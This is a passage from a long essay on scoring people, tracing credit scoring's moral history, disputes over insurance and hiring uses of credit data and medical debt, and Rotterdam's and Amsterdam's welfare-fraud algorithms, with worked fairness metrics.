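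### Whether you could pay, and whether you would

A shopkeeper who knew his customers could decide for himself whom to trust. As the sociologist Barbara Kiviat (2019) explains in *Credit Scoring in the United States*, this was harder for department stores and mail-order catalogues, which sold to strangers. In the 1870s and 1880s merchants began sharing lists of people who hadn't paid. Around the same time, businessmen founded the first consumer credit bureaus. Their agents asked around about people's debts, drinking and gambling, and the bureaus sold the answers to retailers, landlords and employers.

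Josh Lauer's *Creditworthy* (2017) is one of the main histories of this business. Lenders looked for "character, capital, and capacity". Capital was what a borrower owned, capacity included age and business experience, and character meant honesty, habits and local reputation. According to a review from the British think tank CEME, *'Creditworthy' by Josh Lauer*, lenders were concerned less about whether borrowers could repay than whether they would. Lauer had already argued in *The good consumer* (2008) that financial identity is a form of moral identity.

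Lenders had a sensible reason to care about character, since a borrower who had the money to repay could still refuse. But when an agent reported that someone gambled, he passed on his own or the neighbours' opinion of gamblers along with a fact about where the money might go.

In the 1930s some retailers, notably the Chicago mail-order firm Spiegel, began adding up points for an applicant's occupation, marital status, race, income and neighbourhood. Professionals got more points than labourers, and anyone above a threshold got credit. Kiviat, drawing on Lauer, notes that the designers chose some criteria because they thought they were signs of moral fibre, so these lists had much in common with Meritown's. Lenders kept using race into the early 1970s. One scale gave 7 points for being white, 4 for being Hispanic and none for being black.

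In 1941 David Durand, a doctoral student, used statistics to compare good and bad loans from several dozen banks and finance companies and see which traits of the borrowers separated them. The size of the down payment mattered more than income, and women were better risks than men. Lenders took little notice. When the company Fair Isaac offered scoring systems to 50 of them in the late 1950s, only one replied. Credit managers, who interviewed applicants and looked at how they dressed, didn't want to give up judging character.

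Computers and Congress helped to change lenders' minds about scoring. In 1968 the president of a Californian bureau told a House subcommittee that his firm could retrieve any of its 20 million files in two minutes and had no use for "qualitative opinion". The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its amendments then banned lenders from using race, sex and other personal traits. The Federal Reserve distinguished sharply between "statistically sound" methods and all others, so lenders came to see scores as protection against accusations of discrimination.

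### What a modern score contains and predicts

The usual FICO score, Fair Isaac's main product, runs from 300 to 850 and uses only what is in a credit bureau's file. The company says about 35% of the score depends on whether someone has paid on time, 30% on how much they owe, 15% on how long they have used credit, and 10% each on new borrowing and the mix of loans. The score leaves out income, occupation, race and sex. It predicts whether the borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. A statistical procedure finds the weights by checking which entries in past borrowers' files went with falling behind, so nobody has to decide how bad a late payment is.

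Congress has set at least one of the rules for judging borrowers. Since 1970, the Fair Credit Reporting Act has required credit bureaus to drop most bad marks after seven years. The limit reflects a judgement about when to forgive borrowers, since an eight-year-old default might still help to predict a new one.

A lender can turn the prediction into a price. Suppose a share *d* of borrowers with a given score default, and to keep things simple the lender loses the whole loan each time. The interest from everyone else, a share 1 − *d*, has to cover those losses, so over a year the lender breaks even at

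r = d / (1 − d)

If 2% of people with Ben's score default, he pays about $20 on a loan of $1,000. If 10% of people with Ana's score default, she pays about $111. Before lenders adopted this risk-based pricing in the late 1980s and 1990s, many would have turned Ana away.

Since the mid-1990s, lenders have increasingly used scores to predict profit as well. A textbook that Kiviat quotes describes the ideal customer as someone who keeps a high balance and "misses the odd payment but does not default". A Victorian credit manager would have admired a borrower who pays off her card every month, but she may be worth very little to a lender looking for profit.

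### The defence that a score only predicts

The industry says a score measures risk, not character. If 10% of people with files like Ana's default, that figure is correct whether Ana is a good person or a bad one, and the lender doesn't need to know which. After two years, the lender can check how many of them paid. A lender who ignored the difference in risk would have to charge Ben more to cover losses on people like Ana. Data can also correct prejudice, as Durand's finding about women should have done.

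This is a good defence, and it avoids most of the objections to van 't Klooster's virtue score. Nobody has to claim to know Ana's motives or how hard she tried. Hayek wanted rewards to follow usefulness rather than merit, so he would have had little reason to object.

People who make and use scores don't always stick to it, though. The personal finance adviser Suze Orman thinks a credit score should even influence whom you date, and the American Historical Association (2017) quotes her rule as "FICO first". Smith (2025), in *The Gendered Algorithm*, interviewed 25 executives, investors and data scientists at firms that use machine learning to lend through smartphone apps in low- and middle-income countries. They divided creditworthiness into the ability to repay and the willingness to repay, and treated willingness largely as a matter of honesty and trustworthiness. One way to estimate it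 is to look for gambling apps on the borrower's phone, which a bureau agent of the 1880s would have understood at once. (The EU's highest court has also limited the related defence that a bureau merely supplies a number and the lender decides.)

A forecast can be accurate even if the people using it moralise, so none of this proves the industry wrong. Car insurance is a harder test because the forecasts there were accurate and lawmakers still objected.

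### Why an accurate score didn't settle the matter

American car insurers began using credit scores to set prices in the early 1990s, and some drivers' premiums doubled. For *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), Kiviat analysed more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from the dispute that followed. They included congressional hearings, state investigations and minutes of the insurance regulators' national association. She also interviewed state legislators who had worked on a model law. Most of her material consists of public statements, so it is better evidence of which arguments people thought would persuade others than of their private motives.

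Insurance law already had a principle for such disputes, actuarial fairness, under which a price is fair if it matches what the customer will probably cost. By that standard the insurers should have won easily, because after several years of studies most regulators accepted that scores predicted costs. R Street Institute's *Why 'big data' will force insurance companies to think hard about race* credits the scores with letting insurers distinguish risks much more finely, which helped shrink the state pools for drivers whom ordinary insurers turn away.

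Regulators and legislators still wanted to know why the scores worked. An Allstate lawyer told Congress in 2003 that his company relied on the scores' predictive power, not an explanation of it. Michael Miller, an actuary, argued in Florida in 2009 that nobody could prove why any rating factor worked, since past driving tickets don't cause future accidents either. He was right, but most of the lawmakers wanted a plausible account that would help them decide who was to blame, rather than that kind of proof.

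When asked why their neutral predictions worked, the industry's representatives answered with a theory about character. Fair Isaac suggested that people with good credit habits are careful in general, including on the road. An insurance executive in Michigan said that people who show no responsibility about debts are probably the same people who run red lights.

Jay Bradford, the insurance commissioner of Arkansas, had a different theory. Poorer drivers choose policies with lower deductibles and can't afford to absorb a loss, so they file claims. Richer drivers often pay for a $500 dent themselves without filing one. In his view, low income leads to both low scores and more claims.

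Two groups of 1,000 drivers might each have 100 equally expensive accidents a year, with the richer group claiming for 60 of them and the poorer group for 90. A score that picks out the poorer drivers would correctly predict that they make 50% more claims, although they drive no worse. The record of claims could look exactly the same if they were careless drivers who had more accidents. Better predictions of claims wouldn't show whether a group had more accidents or claimed for more of them. This mattered to lawmakers, who would happily let insurers charge more for carelessness but were reluctant to let them charge people more for being poor.

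Critics also asked how people came to have low scores. Georgia's insurance commissioner objected that a score could fall because a lender had left a field blank. During the 2007–08 financial crisis, some banks cut customers' card limits, which lowered the scores of people who hadn't borrowed more. A Michigan legislator complained that his grandparents would pay extra because they had always paid cash. In a 2007 federal study, more than a quarter of African Americans had insurance scores in the lowest tenth, and only 3% had scores in the highest tenth. Insurers replied that the scores predicted claims within every racial group, but critics thought nobody deserved to pay more because of other people's discrimination.

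### The exceptions for misfortune

A council of state insurance legislators wrote a model law, which 29 states adopted in whole or in part. It lists "extraordinary life circumstances" in which an insurer should make an exception for someone with a low score. They include:

- serious illness or injury, including that of a close relative
- the death of a spouse, child or parent
- divorce
- losing a job involuntarily for three months or more
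- identity theft
- military deployment overseas
- an officially declared catastrophe

States also told insurers not to penalise people for shopping around for a mortgage. Several lenders may check a borrower's file within a month because she is desperate or because she is sensibly comparing rates, and her score can be the same either way. Kiviat calls the lawmakers' response "de-commensuration", meaning that they took a single number apart to distinguish people it had rated as equivalent.

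The list includes choices as well as bad luck, since people choose to divorce and many choose to join the army. Lawmakers were also protecting choices they considered justified, and a legislature a century earlier might well have left divorce off. Only one state listed predatory lending, though consumer advocates kept raising it. The exceptions therefore replaced part of the insurers' standard with the legislators' own view of good conduct, although drivers can at least read this view in a statute and vote against the people who wrote it.

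Insurers could reasonably object that if a sick driver and a careless one cost the same to insure, other drivers must cover any discount for the sick one, and they did nothing wrong either. This argument has worked in politics. In 2006, polls suggested that Oregon voters would ban credit scores from insurance pricing, until the industry spent $5 million telling people with good scores that they would be subsidising people with bad ones. Few lawmakers were willing to say that a good score might also be partly due to luck.

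Kiviat points out that actuarial fairness is itself a moral view, since it holds people accountable for their risk whatever caused it. Both sides argued about which individuals should pay more and spent much less time on whether drivers should share these costs, which was an older idea of what insurance was for.

Ordinary Americans seem to reason much as the lawmakers did. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat reports a nationally representative survey in which people drew strong moral distinctions between kinds of data, even after she told them that the data predicted insurance claims or loan defaults.

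### Employers who read the file without a score

About half of American employers consider credit history at least sometimes when hiring. They get the credit report but not the score, and there is no good evidence about how the report's contents relate to behaviour at work. For *The art of deciding with data* (2019), Kiviat interviewed 57 hiring professionals about how they used these reports.

Most of them thought that credit history shed light on moral character, but also that decent people can end up with bad credit. So they looked for the story behind a candidate's debts. In her earlier summary, *An inside view of credit checks in hiring* (2017), Kiviat reports that most would forgive debts that came from job loss, divorce or illness, much as the insurance laws do. But the candidate had to know to bring up such things and sound sorry enough.

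Recruiters disagreed about which debts were excusable. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Employers Use Credit Reports in Hiring Decisions* gives the example of an unpaid card from Best Buy, an electronics chain. One woman called it frivolous spending, but a man thought it might be understandable because electronics break and it's unfair to have to keep paying for them. Several recruiters were sympathetic to student debt, which they or their children also had. One company overlooked medical debt only if the credit report labelled it as medical, so it rejected a man who had put his hospital bills on a credit card.

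Meritown's critics wanted the whole story to be heard, since points leave out intent and context. These employers did listen to applicants' stories, but they made exceptions based on memory and sympathy, and Kiviat's interviews suggest that they favoured applicants whose lives resembled their own. Some also ran the checks to have paperwork to show regulators or customers if an employee later stole something. Firms that didn't check credit relied on other safeguards, such as requiring several people to sign off on large purchases.

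### Should a hospital bill count?

Medical debt makes the question of blame easier to isolate, because people rarely choose to need emergency care. North Carolina's governor, Josh Stein, said that "unlike most other forms of debt, it's not a choice" (quoted in Panhandle Post, 2025). Insurance doesn't prevent it. *Most Americans With Medical Debt Have Health Insurance* (Potter, 2026) summarises an Urban Institute survey in which 26% of insured adults said that they or a relative had medical debt.

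The case for leaving medical debt out of credit reports combines two claims that people often treat as one. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, says that study after study finds medical debt has little or no value in predicting repayment (NCLC, 2025). It also says that the debts are often unavoidable, and that billing is so complicated that many people don't owe the amount recorded, or anything at all.

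Suppose 200 people have the same credit score, 100 because of hospital bills and 100 because of unpaid credit cards. If 5 of the patients and 10 of the cardholders later default, the score is too harsh on the patients, and by its own principles the industry should want to correct it. If 10 default in each group, the score is accurate, and the patients can complain only that they didn't choose the debt. The lender can answer that it will lose the same amount of money either way.

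The Consumer Data Industry Association (2025), which represents the bureaus, argues that leaving medical debt off reports could give lenders "an inaccurate and incomplete picture". Leaving a bill off a report doesn't cancel it, so Ana would still owe the hospital $8,000 and have less to spare for a car loan. In the old lenders' terms, the bill affects her capacity even if it isn't evidence about her character. If NCLC is right about the evidence, however, the debt affects repayment less than one would expect, and the case for removing it needn't rely much on the desert argument. If NCLC is wrong, lawmakers who remove the debts are asking other borrowers to share the cost of Ana's illness. That may well be fair, but it can't be justified as making the score more accurate.

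### Who may keep it off the report

In 2022 the three big bureaus agreed to leave out medical debts that had been paid or were less than a year overdue and, from 2023, those under $500. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued a rule that would have removed the rest from reports to lenders. American Banker's *Texas judges repeals CFPB's medical debt rule* estimates that the remaining debt was $49 billion, owed by roughly 15 million people.

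The bureaus' trade association sued to overturn the rule, and after the change of president the CFPB joined in asking the court to strike down its own rule. A federal court in Texas did so on 11 July 2025. It held that the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets bureaus report medical debts and lenders consider them, as long as the entry doesn't reveal the provider or the treatment.

That left the matter to the states, and NCLC counted 15 states and the District of Columbia with restrictions in September 2026. The dispute is now over whether the federal act overrides these restrictions. In *Fair Credit Reporting Act Preemption of State Laws* (2025), the CFPB reversed its 2022 view and concluded that it generally does, though its opinion is not binding. A federal appeals court upheld an earlier Maine law in 2022, but on 10 August 2026 a district court in Texas struck down a state law that kept certain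 bills from providers outside a patient's insurance network off credit reports.

The Texas judge found the wording of the federal act ambiguous and relied on its history. According to the order in *Consumer Data Industry Association v. State of Texas*, Congress overrode some state laws in 1996 but left states free to pass stronger protections from 2004. In 2003, before that permission took effect, Congress repealed it. The judge concluded that Congress wanted one national standard for adverse information. Orrick's *District court holds FCRA expressly preempts Texas law barring out-of-network medical debts* (2026) notes that the court rejected the broader theory that states cannot regulate the contents of credit reports at all.

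Maine has since replaced its waiting period with a complete ban, which is back before a district court. Debt collectors argue in ACA International's *Second Amended Complaint* (2026) that Colorado's law conflicts with the federal act, and they have also raised a free-speech claim. Colorado asked the court to dismiss part of the case in July 2026. For now, whether a large hospital bill counts against Ana depends on where she lives. The judges have been deciding whether Congress, a regulator or a state may set the rule, without having to decide whether an unchosen debt should count.

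### When market position looks like merit

In *The Ordinal Society* (2024), the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy argue that the trouble goes beyond particular debts, because scores make people's position in the market look like merit. Someone with a steady salary and parents who can lend her money will probably pay on time. Her score is based on the payments, not on the salary or the parents, so it looks like a record of her own conduct. Because the score doesn't include race or class, any gap between groups also looks like a difference in how well their members behave.

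The higher price can then reinforce the low ranking. Ana, who pays $111 for a loan that costs Ben $20, has $91 less for her other bills, so she is more likely to miss one and lower her score again. Fourcade and Healy (2025) say in *Tales of light and darkness* that such systems produce "moral intuitions about deservingness" that hide structural inequalities.

Fourcade had earlier used the phrase "ordinal citizenship" for a society in which people's inclusion, and what they can claim from others, depend increasingly on where they stand on measured scales. The sociologist Christian Joppke observed that the phrase is close to a contradiction, because citizens are supposed to be equals. He thought Fourcade blamed digital technology too much, and traced the change to neoliberal politics and the openness of modern societies. In *The unbearable rightness of being ranked*, Fourcade (2021) answered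 that digital records are one of the main channels through which those forces work.

Yasemin Soysal pointed out that law and the state still matter more to citizenship than any score, and that people sometimes panic about rankings and sometimes ignore them, which fits the indifference that reporters found in Rongcheng. Fourcade largely agreed. Shamus Khan defended markets for including people whom the state had shut out, citing the Stonewall Inn, a gay bar in New York. One can make a similar case for scoring, since risk-based pricing brought in borrowers whom lenders used to refuse. Fourcade accepted that this inclusion is real but replied that it always has drawbacks: a mafia boss could blackmail the bar's customers, and loan sharks charged Black borrowers heavily.

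The insurance dispute suggests that the thesis is about half right. Lawmakers of both parties refused to assume that people had earned their low scores, so people don't automatically treat a number as a moral verdict once they can see it and question it. But voters in Oregon accepted that people with high scores deserved their discounts, and hardly anyone asked how many of them had simply never been ill, divorced or out of work.

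In reviews of *The Ordinal Society*, Michelle Jackson noted that the book offers no remedies, and Hatim Rahman asked for more about resistance. Fourcade and Healy replied that people find these systems convenient and even irresistible, and that people busy improving their own scores will struggle to act together. They may be too pessimistic, since 29 states adopted at least part of a law that excuses some bad scores. But American insurance regulators can see how companies set prices, and federal law requires insurers to tell customers when a credit record has raised their premium, a notice that most people scored by companies never get.

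## Two Dutch cities that scored welfare recipients

Every year Rotterdam calls in some welfare recipients to check that they are still entitled to their benefits, and between 2017 and 2021 a machine-learning model chose many of them. According to *Gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, people who were called in could not properly find out what part the algorithm had played. The auditors also could not trace how the city had settled the ethical questions.

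The model was meant to estimate the chance that an investigator would find something wrong, not to measure anyone's virtue. But its inputs included caseworkers' opinions of people's clothes and attitude, so an official's idea of a good jobseeker could affect who came under suspicion. When Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model, it had to choose between several ways of counting mistakes, and which group does worse depends on the method.

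### How journalists got hold of Rotterdam's model

Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. For *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), its journalists sent more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code.

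According to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*, the city then refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. But the source code of the file containing the charts included the data, without names or postcodes. After months of negotiation, the city also handed over the model.

The consulting firm Accenture had built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. The model used 315 facts about each recipient and consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree was a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the recipient was a woman. Each answer determined the next question, and the last answer led to a number. During training, the software added trees one at a time, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Adding up a person's 500 numbers and rescaling the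 total gave a risk score between 0 and 1.

The city ranked about 30,000 recipients by score and referred the top 10% for investigation, but it investigated only about 1,000 of them in an average year, partly because it might skip people it had checked recently. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address, while investigators went into other people's homes, looked through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Even small errors could lead the city to cut someone's benefits or demand money back.

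### What counted as fraud

The model learned from past investigations, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label covered both deliberate and unintended breaches of the rules, so someone who forgot to report a new flatmate got the same label as someone who had hidden a salary for years. Recipients must report changes in their finances and living situation, and many don't understand how.

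There is a case for grouping honest mistakes with lies, because the city overpays in both situations and officials said they wanted to find such changes early, before people built up large debts. But the label then measures incorrect payments, and calling it fraud turns a high score into a suspicion of dishonesty. People who read Dutch poorly may well make more mistakes on Dutch forms. A model trained on this label can pick up that pattern, and officials can then read it as evidence that migrants cheat.

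Another problem was that the training data did not represent welfare recipients as a whole. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), which Lighthouse produced with WIRED, reports that the data covered 12,707 people, all of whom the city had already investigated. The city had picked some at random and others because of anonymous tips or themed checks, such as checks on all the men in one postcode. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample.

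Suppose men and women break the rules equally often, at a rate of 20%. The city investigates 100 men at random and finds 20 breaches. It also investigates 100 women after tips from neighbours and finds 40, because people who send tips often know something. A model trained on these 200 cases will score women as twice as risky. Nobody outside the city knows whether its data was skewed this way, since officials declined to say how they had selected the people in it. But young people were nearly absent. The data included 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880, even though age was the model's most important input.

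### How a caseworker's note became a number

Of the 315 inputs, 54 were caseworkers' subjective assessments, such as how well someone dealt with setbacks or persuaded others. To show how this worked, the journalists invented a single mother called Sara, whose file included a note that her clothing, makeup or hairstyle was unsuitable for a job application.

The software recorded a 1 if a caseworker had written anything in the comment field and a 0 if the field was blank. "Shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as "shows desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that their notes would be used to calculate a fraud score.

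The conversion recorded only that someone had written a comment. It discarded both the description and the judgement in a word like "motivated", including any prejudice in that judgement. Lighthouse Reports found that people with weak Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude", and that for one invented profile the missing comments slightly raised the score. A caseworker could therefore make someone look riskier by writing nothing, without knowing it.

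### Who scored high, and how well the model predicted

To isolate the effect of one trait, the journalists made two copies of the training data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and changed nothing else. They then ran both copies through the model. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the top tenth. The same test with good and poor Dutch gave a ratio of about 2.2.

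In simple comparisons between real groups, people with money problems were more than twice as likely to score high as people without them, and parents were more than twice as likely as non-parents. But when the journalists changed only whether people had a child, the effect was much smaller, so most of the gap for parents came from other differences between the two groups.

They also started with a typical recipient, a 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam who ranked 16,815th, where anyone above 27,000 risked an investigation. Then they turned him into Sara one step at a time:

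| Change | Places closer to investigation |
|---|---|
| Becomes a woman | 4,542 |
| Has two children | 2,134 |
| Is single after a long relationship | 3,267 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 |

Together the changes add 11,902 places and take her to 28,717, well inside the danger zone. None of them is misconduct, and the last is a common reason for needing welfare.

The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than picking people at random. If random checks find a problem with 21 people in every 100, checking people selected by the model would find about 32, and the other 68 would be investigated needlessly. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the evaluation, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh, since on these figures 1,000 investigations of people the model selected would find roughly 105 more problems than 1,000 random ones.

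Officials relied on that sort of gain to justify the model. Gemeente Rotterdam argued in its *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) that it couldn't interview all of its roughly 33,000 recipients, and that better selection would spare people who had done nothing wrong a heavy investigation. It added that public support for welfare depends on the right people getting it. These are good reasons to want an accurate model, but weaker reasons to use one that was only slightly better than a lottery and concentrated investigations on mothers and people with poor Dutch.

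The journalists couldn't find out whether these groups broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the outcomes. Their tests show whom the model marked as suspicious, but not how often it was right about each group. Even a perfectly accurate score would not have settled the question American legislators asked about car insurance, whether people should pay for a risk they didn't choose.

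van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the inputs carried much older Dutch ideas about who deserves help. From the 1970s, they write, Dutch policy increasingly tied benefits to people's efforts to find work, while publicly funded research linked Black families and single motherhood with reliance on welfare. The model's list of inputs included the length of a recipient's relationship and a mother's age when she first gave birth. These ranked 14th and 16th in importance.

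The second of these is good evidence for their argument, because somebody had to decide to subtract the oldest child's age from the mother's. The ranking is weaker evidence than they suggest. It shows how much the model used an input but not whether that input raised or lowered the score, so by itself it can't show that young mothers scored higher.

### Which facts may count against someone

In June 2023 Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, brought together two academics, an ombudsman, a researcher from another ombudsman's office and an alderman from the city of Tilburg. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues judged each of 17 inputs in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023). They would let a city use age, missed appointments and living arrangements. They rejected gender, postcode, number of children, visits to a psychologist, assertiveness and professional appearance, and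 ruled out free-text notes altogether.

They considered a simple rule against using anything people can't choose, but found that it didn't work. Nobody chooses their age, yet cities already exempt pensioners from these checks, and hardly anyone minds. People can move house in principle, but those on welfare often can't in practice.

The commission's verdict on using low literacy as an input depended on what the city would do with the prediction, even if the prediction was accurate. People who read poorly are more likely to make mistakes in an application, so a city that wanted to help them with the forms would have a good reason to look for them. The commission assumed that the actual investigations were strict checks for violations, so it rejected the input.

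The commission also thought the 500 trees were too complicated to explain to a recipient. A recipient who is told she was selected for missing three appointments can reply that she was in hospital, but she can't say much about a selection based on how 212 trees used her age. The advice wasn't binding, and Rotterdam hadn't asked for it. No one sat on the commission as a welfare recipient, although Algorithm Audit had consulted people who had been investigated.

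### Amsterdam tries to do better

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019, the year the public learned that the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story from interviews with people on both sides. Caseworkers screened every new application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who found nothing wrong more than half the time. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said the city might have "wrongly harassed people" in those cases.

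The city intended Smart Check to take over the first screening and send fewer people to the investigators, with more of them correctly flagged. It estimated that the tool would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collectors.

The designers avoided several of Rotterdam's choices. They used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Their model, an explainable boosting machine, let staff see how each input affected a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

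They also dropped the word "fraud" and used the label "investigation worthy", which the model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. This was fairer to applicants because it didn't accuse anyone of lying, but whether an application is worth investigating is a matter of judgement. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the city admitted its labelling was open to interpretation. One caseworker might investigate a missing bank statement that another would simply ask for, and the wording of their instructions can shift such decisions. The city counted a flag as wrong when an official looked at the case again and didn't think it needed investigating.

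### Four ways to count the same mistakes

The city wanted to know whether the model treated groups equally, and it shared the results with Lighthouse. One can work back from the published percentages to what the first model would do with 1,000 applicants without Dutch nationality and 1,000 with it:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged, but nothing to find | 177 | 137 |
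| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 243 | 261 |
| Not flagged, and nothing to find | 226 | 393 |

These four rows support at least four measures of fairness, which are as follows in Lighthouse Reports' figures:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Who does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged (statistical parity) | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch, by less |
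| Share of flags that are wrong (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| Share of people with nothing to find who are flagged (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch, by most |

Non-Dutch applicants fared about 1.5 times as badly as Dutch applicants on the first measure, but only about 1.3 times as badly on the second. Dutch applicants fared worse on the third, because flags on them were more often mistaken. On the fourth, non-Dutch applicants whose papers were in order were 1.7 times as likely to be investigated as their Dutch counterparts.

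Each of these percentages is calculated correctly. An investigator who wants a flag to mean the same thing for everyone will look at the third. An applicant who has filled in every form correctly will care most about the fourth. Someone who thinks investigators shouldn't investigate one community more than another, whatever they find there, will prefer the first. More data can make each percentage more precise, but it can't show which of these people is right.

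Amsterdam chose the second. Officials had considered what a needless investigation does to people and wanted each group to bear an equal share of that burden. They rejected the third because they thought it was about the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups.

This was a humane choice, but even if it had worked perfectly, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have been more likely to be wrongly flagged than a blameless Dutch one. Only 403 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants had nothing for investigators to find, compared with 530 of the 1,000 Dutch applicants. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 14% of each group, or 140 people, that would have been 35% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to find but only 26% of the Dutch ones.

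### Why a better model wouldn't remove the conflict

One might hope to satisfy everybody by improving the model, but simple algebra limits what that can do. For any group, let *p* be the share of applicants worth investigating, *C* the share of those whom the model catches, and *D* the share of its flags that are wrong. The model then correctly flags *pC* of the group. For every correct flag there are *D*/(1 − *D*) wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the people with nothing to find, who make up 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate, *F*:

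F = [p / (1 − p)] × [D / (1 − D)] × C

In Amsterdam's test, *p* was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. If a model caught 60% of the cases worth investigating in both groups, and a third of its flags were wrong in both, the formula would give a false positive rate of 44% for non-Dutch applicants and 27% for Dutch ones. That gap is close to the real model's. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, in "Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact", and later reviewed the design of Lighthouse's Rotterdam experiment.

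The city could make *D* and *F* equal across the groups, but only by catching a smaller share of the non-Dutch cases that needed investigating. A more accurate model can reduce several gaps at once, but as long as *p* differs between groups and the model makes mistakes, some of the measures will remain unequal across the groups. Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem by comparing it to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing one bias always increases another.

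*p* also depends on officials' judgements about which cases deserved a closer look. If they were quicker to see a problem in a foreigner's file, those judgements caused part of the difference between 60% and 47%.

### Changing how much each past case counts

The first model also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as people with a Western one. The team knew the city would cancel the project unless they fixed this, so they changed how much each training example counted.

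In an invented example, 60 of 100 past cases with a non-Western nationality have the label "investigation worthy". The team counts each of those 60 as five sixths of a case and each of the other 40 as one and a quarter, so both sets add up to 50. Fewer than half of the cases with a Western nationality have the label, so there the team gives labelled cases more weight and the others less. The model then learns from data in which nationality and the label are no longer correlated.

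If caseworkers had judged the two groups differently, reweighting the old case files corrects their mistake. If applicants with a non-Western nationality really had made more errors, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch, the city was deciding that this difference shouldn't affect whom it investigated. Both decisions are defensible, but the second is a value judgement, and few applicants would think to look for it in the weights on old case files.

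It worked on the test data, where Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't looked at. In internal tests, the model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

### The people the city asked

Amsterdam consulted widely on its system for scoring welfare recipients. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the system, but the Participation Council, a group of 15 welfare recipients and advocates who advised the city on benefits, did not approve it.

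City staff first presented the plan to the Council in the autumn of 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, said the members wanted to know whether it would help or harm them. They were still not persuaded after two more meetings. The city made changes at their request, including using fewer inputs and leaving out age, but in March 2022 the Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. The members argued that running every application through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% were fraudulent.

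Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Council would ever have agreed, and said there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may have been right that its members had already made up their minds. But people who have had investigators in their homes know something about the harm a wrong flag does that Deloitte doesn't, and their objection wasn't only emotional. The officials had asked how to distribute needless investigations fairly, while the Council was asking whether the city should score applicants at all.

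The 3% figure doesn't settle that question. Smart Check looked for errors as well as fraud, and caseworkers already screened every application, so people could have made much the same complaint about the old process.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected on other grounds. He wrote that balancing the model for nationality wouldn't guarantee fairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes, and that nobody could test every combination of characteristics. He also doubted that it was legitimate to judge people by predictions based on past behaviour.

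The elected city council first heard about Smart Check in March 2023, when the work was nearly finished. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the officials were informing the council rather than asking it. She thought their many protocols had obscured political questions that the council had never debated, such as what counts as bias and when profiling is justified.

Better safeguards might not have won recipients' support. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, researchers found that even a right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in the use of AI in welfare decisions. The researchers recommend involving recipients in the design. Amsterdam did so to some extent, but went ahead without their agreement.

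### The pilot, and the case for continuing

In Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check, the officials argued that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and found more of the right cases with fewer needless checks. A member of staff would check every flag, and different staff would investigate and make the final decision.

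Amsterdam also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few cities do. Caseworkers working without the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, while the first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged men and foreigners more often. So the model hadn't simply copied the caseworkers whose work it was trained on.

The city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding cases worth investigating. Its bias had also reversed, so that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Dutch applicants were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

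The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applications, because more than half of the training examples had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Raising it would have cut the number of flags, but nobody has explained why the bias changed direction. Some of that change may have been chance, since there were so few applications.

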